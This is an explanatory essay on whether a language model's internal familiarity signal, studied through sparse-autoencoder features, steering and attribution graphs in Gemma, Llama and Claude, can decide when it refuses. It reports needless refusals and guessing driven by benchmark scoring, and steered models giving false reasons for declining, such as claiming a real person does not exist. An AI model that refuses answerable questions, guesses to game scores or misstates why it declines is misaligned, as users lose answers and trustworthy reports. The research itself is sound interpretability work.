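# Can a language model's sense of familiarity be trusted to decide when it should refuse?

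## What is a familiarity signal, and what would make a refusal honest?

A language model is a program that continues text. Chat systems built on such models answer many factual questions using information stored in their internal numbers during training. When training has left no usable information, a model may produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination, or reply that it does not know. A *familiarity signal* is a pattern inside the model that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and changing it can make either reply more likely. The signal is available before the model starts its answer, so it could be used to decide when to refuse. Whether it is a good basis for that decision depends on what a user should be able to learn from a refusal.

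The question "When was the basketball player Wilson Brown born?" has no answer because Brown is an invented player from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models register names. Somebody presumably knows the answer to "Who was LeBron James's first dentist?", but hardly any text will mention it, even though James is among the most famous athletes alive. A model should very probably reply "I don't know" to both questions. A rule that refuses only when a name is unfamiliar will handle the Brown question correctly but let the model invent a dentist for James.

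Fame belongs to the *entity* a question is about, such as a person, city, film or book, but the user wants an *attribute*, one particular fact about it. A name can appear in millions of training sentences while a given fact about its bearer appears in one or none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect errors on such rare facts. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. People have a similar problem with the *feeling of knowing*, the judgement that an answer they cannot recall is still in memory.

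### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "LeBron James" may become three or four tokens. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, the *activations*, which a stack of *layers* revises in turn. Early layers combine the pieces of a name, and by the middle of the stack the activations at the name's last token ("James" or "Brown") carry information about the whole name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for familiarity in those activations.

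A list of $n$ activations is a point in $n$-dimensional space. A *direction* is a vector in that space that corresponds to some property of the input. If $x$ is the activations at the end of a name and $d$ is a direction that corresponds to recognised names, the familiarity reading is $x \cdot d$, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. It should be large at "James" and small at "Brown".

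Researchers have two common ways to find such a direction. A *probe* is a simple classifier: the researcher collects activations for many names, labels each name as recognised or not, and fits the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels while it trains. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them,

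$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant and a penalty during training keeps most of the weights $a_j$ at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is a *feature*, or in some papers a latent. At "James" the active features might include one for basketball and one that is active on recognised names of every kind. The researcher still has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to, and that step does need labelled examples.

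Finding a direction shows only that the information is present, and a model may carry information that plays no part in its replies. *Steering* tests for an effect. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and watches whether the replies change. Adding a recognised-name direction to the question about Wilson Brown, for instance, turned a refusal into an invented answer in the experiments of Ferrando and colleagues.

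A *gate* is a rule that uses a signal for each question to decide whether the model should answer or refuse. It is a further step towards practical use. Steering with a fixed strength pushes every question the same way. A gate can treat James and Brown differently, but its decisions can only be as good as the signal.

### When a refusal is honest

Chat models also refuse requests that they could fulfil, such as a request for help with a crime. Ferrando and colleagues use the term *knowledge refusal* only when a model declines for reasons such as missing information, with no safety concern involved. The two kinds of refusal may work differently inside the model. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, which Ferrando and colleagues build on, traced refusals of harmful requests to a single direction, but a direction for "harmful" may have little to do with a direction for "unfamiliar". The distinction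 also matters for honesty, because a knowledge refusal makes a claim about the model's own ignorance that can be false, whereas a model can be right to refuse a harmful request even when it knows how to fulfil it.

Work on abstention often has a broader scope. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts as abstention any response that refrains from a direct answer, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question. Its test set includes questions that nobody could answer as written. One example gives a dog's prescription as 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. More knowledge of veterinary medicine would not help. The dentist question, by contrast, has an answer that a better-informed model could supply.

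A question is therefore *answerable* here if a particular model would answer it correctly under stated conditions, which must include details such as whether the model may search the web and how long it may reason. We can test this by asking the model the dentist question ten times, without allowing refusals, and comparing the names it gives with the truth. We have to choose how many of the ten must be right for the answer to count as reliable, and a threshold that suits a pub quiz would be reckless for a drug dose.

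An *honest abstention* is then a knowledge refusal that meets two conditions:

- The model's own answer would have been unreliable.
- The reason that the model gives for declining is true.

The word "honest" carries no claim about intentions here. It asks whether the refusal matches the facts about the model.

Most tests look only at reliability, but a model can refuse the right question and still misinform. Suppose a model declines the dentist question with "I am not familiar with LeBron James". It is right to decline, but the reason it gives is false. A true one would be "I know who he is, but I don't know that detail". Ferrando and colleagues detect knowledge refusals by searching for stock phrases, including "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". That phrase poorly describes what the model lacks when the question is about a birth date. Their count is a fair measure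 of how often a model declines, but it was never meant to measure whether the explanation is true.

Users decide what to do next based on the reason a system gives for refusing. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether models can monitor their own thinking, describes clinical systems that may need to say "I don't know" because the evidence conflicts, key patient information is missing, or the question is outside the system's scope. A clinician would order a test in one of these cases and call a specialist in another. If the system refused at the right moments but always gave the same reason, the clinician wouldn't know which to do.

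Leaving the stated reason aside for a moment, every question falls into one of four cells.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable** | Correct answer | *Needless refusal* |
| **Not answerable** | *False answer* | Warranted refusal (honest if the reason is true) |

Kalai and colleagues give a clear example of a *false answer*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A *needless refusal* is the opposite error, in which a model wrongly says it does not know. Users have a hard time spotting this error because they get no answer to check.

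A model can avoid false answers by refusing everything, or needless refusals by answering everything, so Kirichenko and colleagues measure both recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were called for. In models from 2024 and early 2025, they found precision generally high and recall poor on most of their 20 datasets. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average. The datasets lean towards questions with missing context or false premises, so the results apply only loosely to cases where a model simply doesn't know a fact, but they suggest that models of that period mostly erred by answering when they should have abstained.

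### Scoring a signal

To judge whether a signal could drive a gate, researchers usually report its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen positive case than for a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Whoever runs the test decides what counts as a positive case, and that choice greatly affects the results. Here are five questions with invented familiarity readings.

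| Question | Reading | Name recognised? | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Michael Jordan born? | 9 | yes | yes |
| Who was LeBron James's first dentist? | 8 | yes | no |
| Who directed *12 Angry Men*? | 7 | yes | yes |
| In which country is the village of Saint-Aubin-des-Bois? | 3 | no | yes |
| When was the player Wilson Brown born? | 1 | no | no |

If the positive cases are the recognised names, there are three positives and two negatives, which makes six pairs. The recognised name has the higher reading in all six, so the AUROC is 1.0. If the positive cases are instead the answerable questions, there are again three positives and two negatives, but the unanswerable dentist question, at 8, has a higher reading than the answerable questions about *12 Angry Men* and the French village. The same signal now orders only four of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of about 0.67.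 A paper that reported the perfect score would be accurate about names, but a reader who took it as a measure of how well the signal identifies answerable questions would be badly misled.

Relying on familiarity can lead a model to answer when it should refuse, or to refuse when it could answer correctly. For example, a model that has never seen the name Saint-Aubin-des-Bois can still infer from the spelling that the village is in France.

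AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so a developer can't use it to choose the cut-off. A gate that refuses below 5 would give one false answer, about the invented dentist, and needlessly refuse one question, about the village. Raising the cut-off to 8.5 would prevent the false answer but also make the gate refuse the question about *12 Angry Men*.

Psychologists use the same measure for confidence. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes it as the chance that a random correct answer received higher confidence than a random incorrect one, and gives a value of 0.778 for the older model GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. The paper separates this sensitivity from calibration, which is whether answers given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. GPT-3.5 was overconfident on the same questions.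 A signal can rank answers fairly well while its absolute level is much too high, and a gate with a fixed cut-off would then let through too many bad answers.

### How often models guess

Current models still guess a great deal, though some do so far less than others. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, which according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page that describes the test, defines its "hallucination rate" as

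$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't get right, which is a much smaller share of the whole test.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort settings. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

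Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate of wrong answers applies to the remaining 42% and comes to just under 5% of the whole test. Opus 5.5's net score of 48, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, implies that it answered about 65% correctly and about 17% incorrectly. Opus therefore got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Knowing facts and declining to guess are evidently separate abilities, and they can change separately from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate then rose for GPT-6.2 Astra.

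A low rate is limited evidence of good judgement, because needless refusals also lower it. They count as "not attempted" in the denominator, so a model that refused all 3,000 questions would score a perfect 0%. Carbon's 11% shows that it rarely guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the declined questions Carbon could have answered.

Models may guess so much partly because of how developers score them. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure will then outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up optimising for guessing.

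If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or refusal earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so any guess with a chance of success is worth making. Under a net score that subtracts wrong answers, the guess earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Artificial Analysis has moved partway in this direction. Its Intelligence Index gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to a low hallucination rate, which gives developers a reason to make their models refuse more often. The accuracy component penalizes needless refusals, but neither component measures whether the reason a model gives for refusing is true.

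## How does a language model register that it knows a name, and how does that control refusal?

Most of the evidence on familiarity signals comes from two investigations of models released in 2024. Ferrando and colleagues searched small open models for features that separate known names from unknown ones. Researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models declined a question about a name it did not know. Both groups could make a model refuse or answer by changing the features they found. A 2026 audit showed that the best-studied of these features has a large effect on refusals only when researchers push it far outside its normal range, so its role in ordinary refusals is less certain than the first results suggested.

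### Sorting names into known and unknown

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each player came with a birthplace, birth date and teams, for example, and each song with an artist, album, year and genre. They turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, complete it. They then checked the completion against the database, allowing for small differences in spelling.

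An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer. These labels depend on what the model could recall, which makes them better for studying refusal than a measure of fame. But each label applies to the whole entity. If Gemma knew a player's birthplace and teams but not his birth date, the player was still "known", even though Gemma would get a question about his birth date wrong.

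The labels also contain some errors, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. A model can correctly guess the genre of a song it never encountered in training, or have learned a lot about a city but none of the facts in the test. Discarding the middle group reduces this noise, which is sensible when looking for a signal. But it also makes the task easier than deciding when to refuse in practice, because users also ask about half-known names.

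The next step was to run the model on these names and record which sparse-autoencoder features were active at each name's last token. For feature $j$ in layer $l$, let $f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}$ be the share of known names on which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$ the share of unknown names. The *separation score* for detecting known names is

$$s^{\text{known}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j},$$

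and the score for detecting unknown names is the same difference with its sign reversed. A feature that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. In Gemma 2 2B, the smaller of the two Gemma models in the study, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. That fits the idea that early layers must first assemble a name from its pieces.

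A high score could still come from a feature that works only for films. To find features that work for every kind of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types $t$ and picked the feature whose lowest score was highest:

$$\text{known-entity feature} = \arg\max_{l,j}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{known},t}_{l,j}.$$

By this rule, a feature that scores 0.5 on all four types ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three types and 0.1 on the fourth. They chose an unknown-entity feature in the same way. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of tokens in random text, since it would not be specific to names.

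The two selected features respond to small changes in a name. "Michael Jordan" activates the known-entity feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity feature. Similarly, "Yellow Submarine" activates the known-entity feature and "Turquoise Submarine" the unknown-entity feature. Both features also work outside the four original entity types. The known-entity feature activates on the company name Dropbox, and the unknown-entity feature activates on the name of an invented sea.

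Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows the share of titles that activated each feature.

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The results are in the expected direction in all three models, including Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. But in both Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature did not activate for nearly half of the songs. Some new titles may repeat phrases the models had already seen, so the true error rate is hard to determine. Still, a gate that refused only when this feature was active would not have refused for many of these songs.

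In Gemma 2 2B, the features' activity has little or no correlation with how predictable a token is. Famous names are easy to predict (after "12 Angry", the next word is almost certainly "Men"), so the known-entity feature might merely register that a token was expected. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text by comparing each feature's activity with the probability the model had given the token before reading it. The correlations were 0.067 for the known-entity feature and zero for the unknown-entity feature.

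This is evidence that predictability isn't the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence than those numbers suggest. Both features are inactive on more than 99% of tokens, so a correlation over all tokens reveals little about what happens at names. Tokens did tend to be less predictable than usual where the unknown-entity feature was active. A stronger test would compare names that appeared equally often in training but that the model had learned different amounts about.

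### Turning refusals up and down

The features came from the base version of Gemma, which was trained only to continue text. Refusals come mostly from the chat version, which Google trained further to answer questions and sometimes decline them. Ferrando and colleagues suspected that this further training had made use of a signal already present in the base model. To test this, they steered the chat model with the base model's features.

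They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The steering strength $\alpha$ was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the original activation vector.

Without steering, Gemma 2 2B refused some of the questions and invented answers to others. With the unknown-entity feature added, it refused almost all of them, for every type of entity. The same feature also made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, though it could make the model invent a biography in individual cases such as Wilson Brown's. The researchers also steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength to check whether any push of that size would have the same effect.

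They made one change that worked by removal. For each weight matrix $W$ that writes into the activations, they subtracted the part that lies along the unknown-entity direction $d$, a vector of length one:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d.$$

After this edit, no component of the model can write along $d$, and refusals dropped sharply. This is better evidence that the signal plays a role in normal refusals than the effect of an enormous addition is. However, the edit affects every layer and every token, so it does not show that the signal's value at the name is what mattered.

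The effects were weaker in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, adding the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

The results of steering are sensitive to its strength. When asked where Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it does not know, was born, the unsteered Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin, Germany". At a steering strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it couldn't find any information about him. At 500, which is inside the range the researchers used, it began to describe him as a professional soccer player. By 800 the text itself was damaged. The reasons Gemma gave for not answering changed with the strength although its knowledge of Barnhorst had not, and the reply at 400 implied a search that never took place.

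### How the signal affects access to facts

Steering with the unknown-entity feature might make the model unwilling to answer, and it might also make the answer harder for the model to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues found signs of the second effect in the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information from one token to another. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights contribute more to the information the head moves.

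To see which components matter for recalling a fact, researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a question about a known entity and saved its activations. They then ran it on an unknown entity, replaced one activation at a time with the saved version, and measured how far the output moved towards the known entity's answer. They found that early attention heads combine the pieces of the name at its last token, and later heads then carry particular attributes from there to the end of the sentence, where the model must produce its answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads, in layer 18, favoured words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, while another in layer 20 favoured "NBA" and "basketball".

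These later heads pay more attention to a name when the model knows it. Adding the unknown-entity feature lowered their attention even to known names, and adding the known-entity feature raised it. To check that these effects did not come merely from disturbing the model, the researchers compared each feature with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B outperformed nine of the ten.

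For the Gemma models, these comparisons used a steering strength of 100, well below the 400 or more in the refusal experiment. If steering stops the attention heads from retrieving Michael Jordan's sport, then "I don't know" may be partly true of the steered model, even though the same model could have answered without steering. Attention weights alone can't show whether this happens. To find out, a researcher would have to prevent the steered model from refusing and check whether it still answered "basketball".

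The features also somewhat affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" as the next word. It favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature to questions about known entities weakened that preference, and adding the known-entity feature to questions about unknown ones strengthened it slightly. So the model had a signal that separated known from unknown entities, but its direct answers were biased towards "Yes" for both. Asking a model whether it knows a name is evidently a poor substitute for reading that signal, at least in a model this small.

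### A different signal for wrong answers

The entity features are active at the name, often before the model has processed which attribute the user wants. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for another kind of feature at the end of the question, just before the answer begins. They used chat models, excluded the questions the model refused, and searched for the features whose activity differed most between correctly and incorrectly answered questions.

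For each feature they computed a $t$-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/n_{\text{error}}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the feature's average activation in a group, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of questions. The denominator makes a difference count for less when the activations vary widely. As before, they favoured features that worked across the different types of entity.

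The best feature in Gemma 2B, a model from the previous Gemma generation, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. This result excludes players because the model refused nearly all questions about them. In general text, the feature also activates on statements that something is undisclosed or undecided, for example that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

An AUROC of 0.73 is far too low for the feature to decide alone when the model should refuse. But the positive cases are the model's actual errors, so this score is more relevant to answerability than a much higher score for separating known names from unknown ones would be. It also covers only questions the model had chosen to answer, so it measures what the feature could add after the model's own refusals.

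### Refusal as the default in Claude

Ferrando and colleagues showed that familiarity features can change whether a model refuses, but they did not identify the steps in between. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers built a substitute for Claude by training 30 million features to reproduce the work of certain layers. They then drew an *attribution graph* for one prompt at a time, a map of which features raised or lowered the activity of others, ending at the next word of the reply. The substitute is imperfect, so a graph gives only a hypothesis about the real model. They tested the hypothesis by raising or lowering groups of features in Claude itself.

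The main example was Michael Batkin, a name Claude did not recognise. Without the usual chat format, Claude completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. This was a reasonable prediction, since such a sentence nearly always ends with a sport. When asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

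In the attribution graph for the apology, features for sport pushed Claude towards naming a sport, but a stronger group, which Lindsey and colleagues labelled "can't answer", pushed it towards apologising. The "can't answer" features received direct input from features that are active on almost any exchange between a user and the assistant, so the researchers inferred that Claude leans towards declining by default.

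The pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names fed into "unknown name" features, which gave the "can't answer" features further support. The "unknown name" features, too, seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

Something must then turn the refusal off when Claude knows the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues repeated the analysis for Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated a group of "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive.

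This account makes predictions, and the researchers tested several:

- Raising the "known answer" features on the Batkin question should remove the refusal. It did, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.
- Lowering those features on the Jordan question should make Claude less willing to answer. It sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" in place of a sport.
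- Raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question might be expected to cause a refusal. It did not.

The same mechanism appeared outside sport. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but raising the "known answer" features led it to invent one.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes how a default of this kind can fail. If Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" features may still suppress the refusal, and Claude makes something up. An error about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits this description. The reverse failure should also occur. If the features stay inactive for the name of someone Claude has the right fact about, the default remains in place and Claude refuses needlessly.

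Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and they concluded that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Their graphs also take the model's attention weights as given, so they could not have shown the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, even if Claude has it.

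In both studies, recognising a name can suppress refusal, but different interventions worked. In Gemma, the unknown-entity feature easily produced refusals, but the known-entity feature did little to remove them. In Claude, the "known answer" features removed a refusal, but the "unknown name" features could not create one for Jordan. Differences in the models, tools or intervention strengths could explain this. Anyone designing a refusal gate will probably need to search for suitable features again in each model, because a feature with a familiar label may not do the same job.

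### Is the signal in one place?

A small 2026 replication, posted on an online forum, looked for Claude's circuit in the base version of Gemma 2 2B and found a less clear-cut result. When completing the sentence about each person's sport, Gemma gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8% for Jordan and 3.4% for Batkin. The author identified 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. Adding them at twice their original activity made "basketball" the most likely answer for Batkin, at 12.5%, but at five times their original activity, its probability fell to 1.6%.

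Removing those 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by about 29. Removing the 106 features that were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein, but for none of the unknown names, made almost no difference. Recognition in this model may therefore be spread over thousands of features.

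This experiment deserves only as much weight as a forum post. It used five pairs of English names, and the features specific to Jordan surely include some for basketball, so adding them could supply the answer even if familiarity plays no role. The base model also lacks Claude's habit of declining to answer, so the experiment could not test the default refusal. Its best contribution is the comparison with random features, which makes the large effect of removing thousands of features much less impressive.

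Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, provide better evidence that single features account for little of the effect. They examined the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had chosen in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 13 and 15. They first confirmed that both features separate known from unknown entities. On 800 names held out from the original search, the AUROC was 0.87 for the known-entity feature and 0.75 for the unknown-entity feature.

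The steering result also held up, though the effect was smaller. On 400 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity feature at a strength of 400 raised refusals from 33% to 79%. Che and Li used another language model to judge whether each reply withheld an answer. The original method, which searched for stock phrases, would have counted 92% of the same steered replies as refusals. A phrase search can count a reply as a refusal even if it apologises and then answers anyway.

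Their judge also sorted the refusals by the reason given. Of the 316 steered refusals, 116 expressed a lack of knowledge, 105 rejected the entity or the premise of the question, for example by saying that the person did not exist, and 79 cited a limitation such as missing access or tools. The names came from Wikidata, so a claim that the player or film does not exist is false. Steering more than doubled the number of refusals, but the mix of reasons was much the same as before, so the quality of the explanations stayed about the same.

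Che and Li then tested whether the feature affects refusals at the values it normally takes. On their questions it was typically about 5 and never exceeded 32, while the published steering raises it to about 118. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, changed the refusal rate from 37.0% to 38.5%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to 118 raised the rate to 49.0%.

Both edits applied only to the last token of the name. Even the extreme value added just 12 percentage points there, compared with 46 when the researchers also steered the tokens that follow. Most of the well-known effect seems to come from steering later tokens, after the point where the model registers the name.

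Che and Li ran a more direct test by swapping signals between questions. They paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. Gemma refused the unknown group 28 percentage points more often. They copied a signal's natural value from the unknown question into the known one and measured how much of the refusal gap appeared. Then they copied in the other direction and measured how much of the gap disappeared. They tested the two published features and a broader direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B they tested only the broader direction, on 400 pairs.

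| Signal | Share of the gap created by copying in "unknown" | Share of the gap removed by copying in "known" |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average-difference direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average-difference direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four single-feature results is clearly different from zero. The broader direction had a much larger effect, which suggests that familiarity does affect refusals but that a single feature captures little of it. In Gemma, removing the "unknown" value eliminated most of the gap. In Llama, adding it was enough to create nearly all of the gap, but removing it hardly reduced the gap, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

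The test can detect effects at natural values. When Che and Li fitted a direction to prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse, setting that direction to its natural "refuse" value raised refusals by 29 percentage points. The weak results for the entity features are therefore informative, although a sample of 148 pairs could have missed a small effect.

### Cause, explanation and self-knowledge

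These experiments leave little doubt that changing a model's activations along a familiarity direction can change whether it refuses. They support a weaker conclusion about ordinary refusals, which is that some broad representation of familiarity contributes, with large differences between models. All the models date from 2024, and most are small. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also describes a direction that identified invented entities without error but barely changed the model's behaviour.

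A gate can use the signal as long as it is accurate, even if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Whether the signal causes the refusal matters more for explaining it. If a model declines and says "I don't recognise this name", that explanation is true only if failing to recognise the name contributed to the refusal. When a researcher steers the model into refusing, something else is the decisive cause, so the explanation may be false even if refusing is a good idea.

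It is harder to say whether any of this amounts to self-knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features represent something about the model's own capabilities, and Lindsey and colleagues write of "primitive 'metacognitive' circuits". Both claims have some basis, because the features distinguish entities by what the model can recall. But a signal that only reflected how often a name appeared in training would look much the same, since models can usually recall more about names that appeared often. Ferrando and colleagues also warn that the awareness they found may not extend beyond recalling facts to other kinds of self-knowledge.

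In one experiment, Che and Li asked about the same entity under a common and a rare name, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised the rate of correct answers by 11 percentage points and also raised the known-entity feature. The feature therefore responds to the wording of the question. This is useful because the feature is higher for the wording that the model answers more accurately.

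Copying the full set of activations at that token from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none. The activations at the name therefore contain what helps the model find the fact, and the known-entity feature is at most a sign of it. If a developer turned the feature up, the model would appear more familiar with BFP4F without having any more information about the game.

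## Why do familiar questions feel answerable to people?

A person who cannot recall the capital of Australia may still feel sure they would recognise it. Psychologists have studied this feeling of knowing since the 1960s, and have disagreed mainly about whether it comes from the answer, which is in memory but out of reach, or from the question, which looks like one the person should be able to answer. Experiments that separate these possibilities mostly suggest that it comes from the question. They also show that people can become more confident about an answer without finding it any easier to recall.

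### Testing a feeling about a missing answer

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether the feeling of knowing was accurate. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe the method. People first try to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they miss, they predict whether they would recognise the right answer. They then take a multiple-choice test, where the options for the planet question are Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. People can recognise answers that they remember too weakly to recall, so if the feeling is accurate, they should do best on the questions they expected to get right. In Hart's two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly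 accurate.

Psychologists usually score this accuracy with a correlation called *gamma*, which compares questions two at a time. It uses every pair in which the person recognised one answer but not the other. A pair is concordant if the recognised answer had the stronger feeling of knowing, and discordant if it had the weaker one. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

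Here are invented results for one person who failed to recall five answers. A rank of 5 marks the strongest feeling.

| Question | Answer | Rank of feeling | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | 5 | yes |
| Which Union general won at Gettysburg? | Meade | 4 | no |
| Who invented the wireless radio? | Marconi | 3 | yes |
| Which planet is the largest? | Jupiter | 2 | yes |
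| Who was Socrates' most famous student? | Plato | 1 | no |

Pairing each of the three recognised answers with each of the two unrecognised ones gives six pairs. Canberra ranks above both Meade and Plato, which gives two concordant pairs. Marconi and Jupiter each rank above Plato but below Meade, which adds two concordant and two discordant pairs. Gamma is therefore $(4-2)/(4+2)$, or about 0.33.

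Gamma is 1 when every pair is in the right order, 0 at chance and −1 when every pair is in the wrong order. If no two questions have the same rank, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so this person's AUROC would be 0.67.

Real people score about as well as this invented one. Nelson and colleagues had 32 students rank 21 questions they had just got wrong, by repeatedly choosing the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. The average gamma was 0.29, and it was 0.28 in a second experiment, in which 43 students took the recognition test. At that level, students' rankings put about 64% of pairs in the right order.

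Some of the inaccuracy comes from the test, because with four options a person who knows nothing will still be right a quarter of the time, and someone who cannot recognise Marconi as the answer may choose him by eliminating Morse and Bell. The judgements were also unstable. When students in the second experiment compared the same two questions again, they reversed their choice 17% of the time.

### Two explanations for the same result

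An obvious explanation for Hart's result is that people have a monitor that can detect an answer in memory before they retrieve it. *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge* (Koriat, 1995) calls this the trace-access view. Hart's version uses two thresholds. If the link between "capital of Australia" and "Canberra" is above the higher threshold, the person recalls the name. If it is only above the lower one, they can't recall the name but feel that they know it. If it is below both, they feel that they don't know it.

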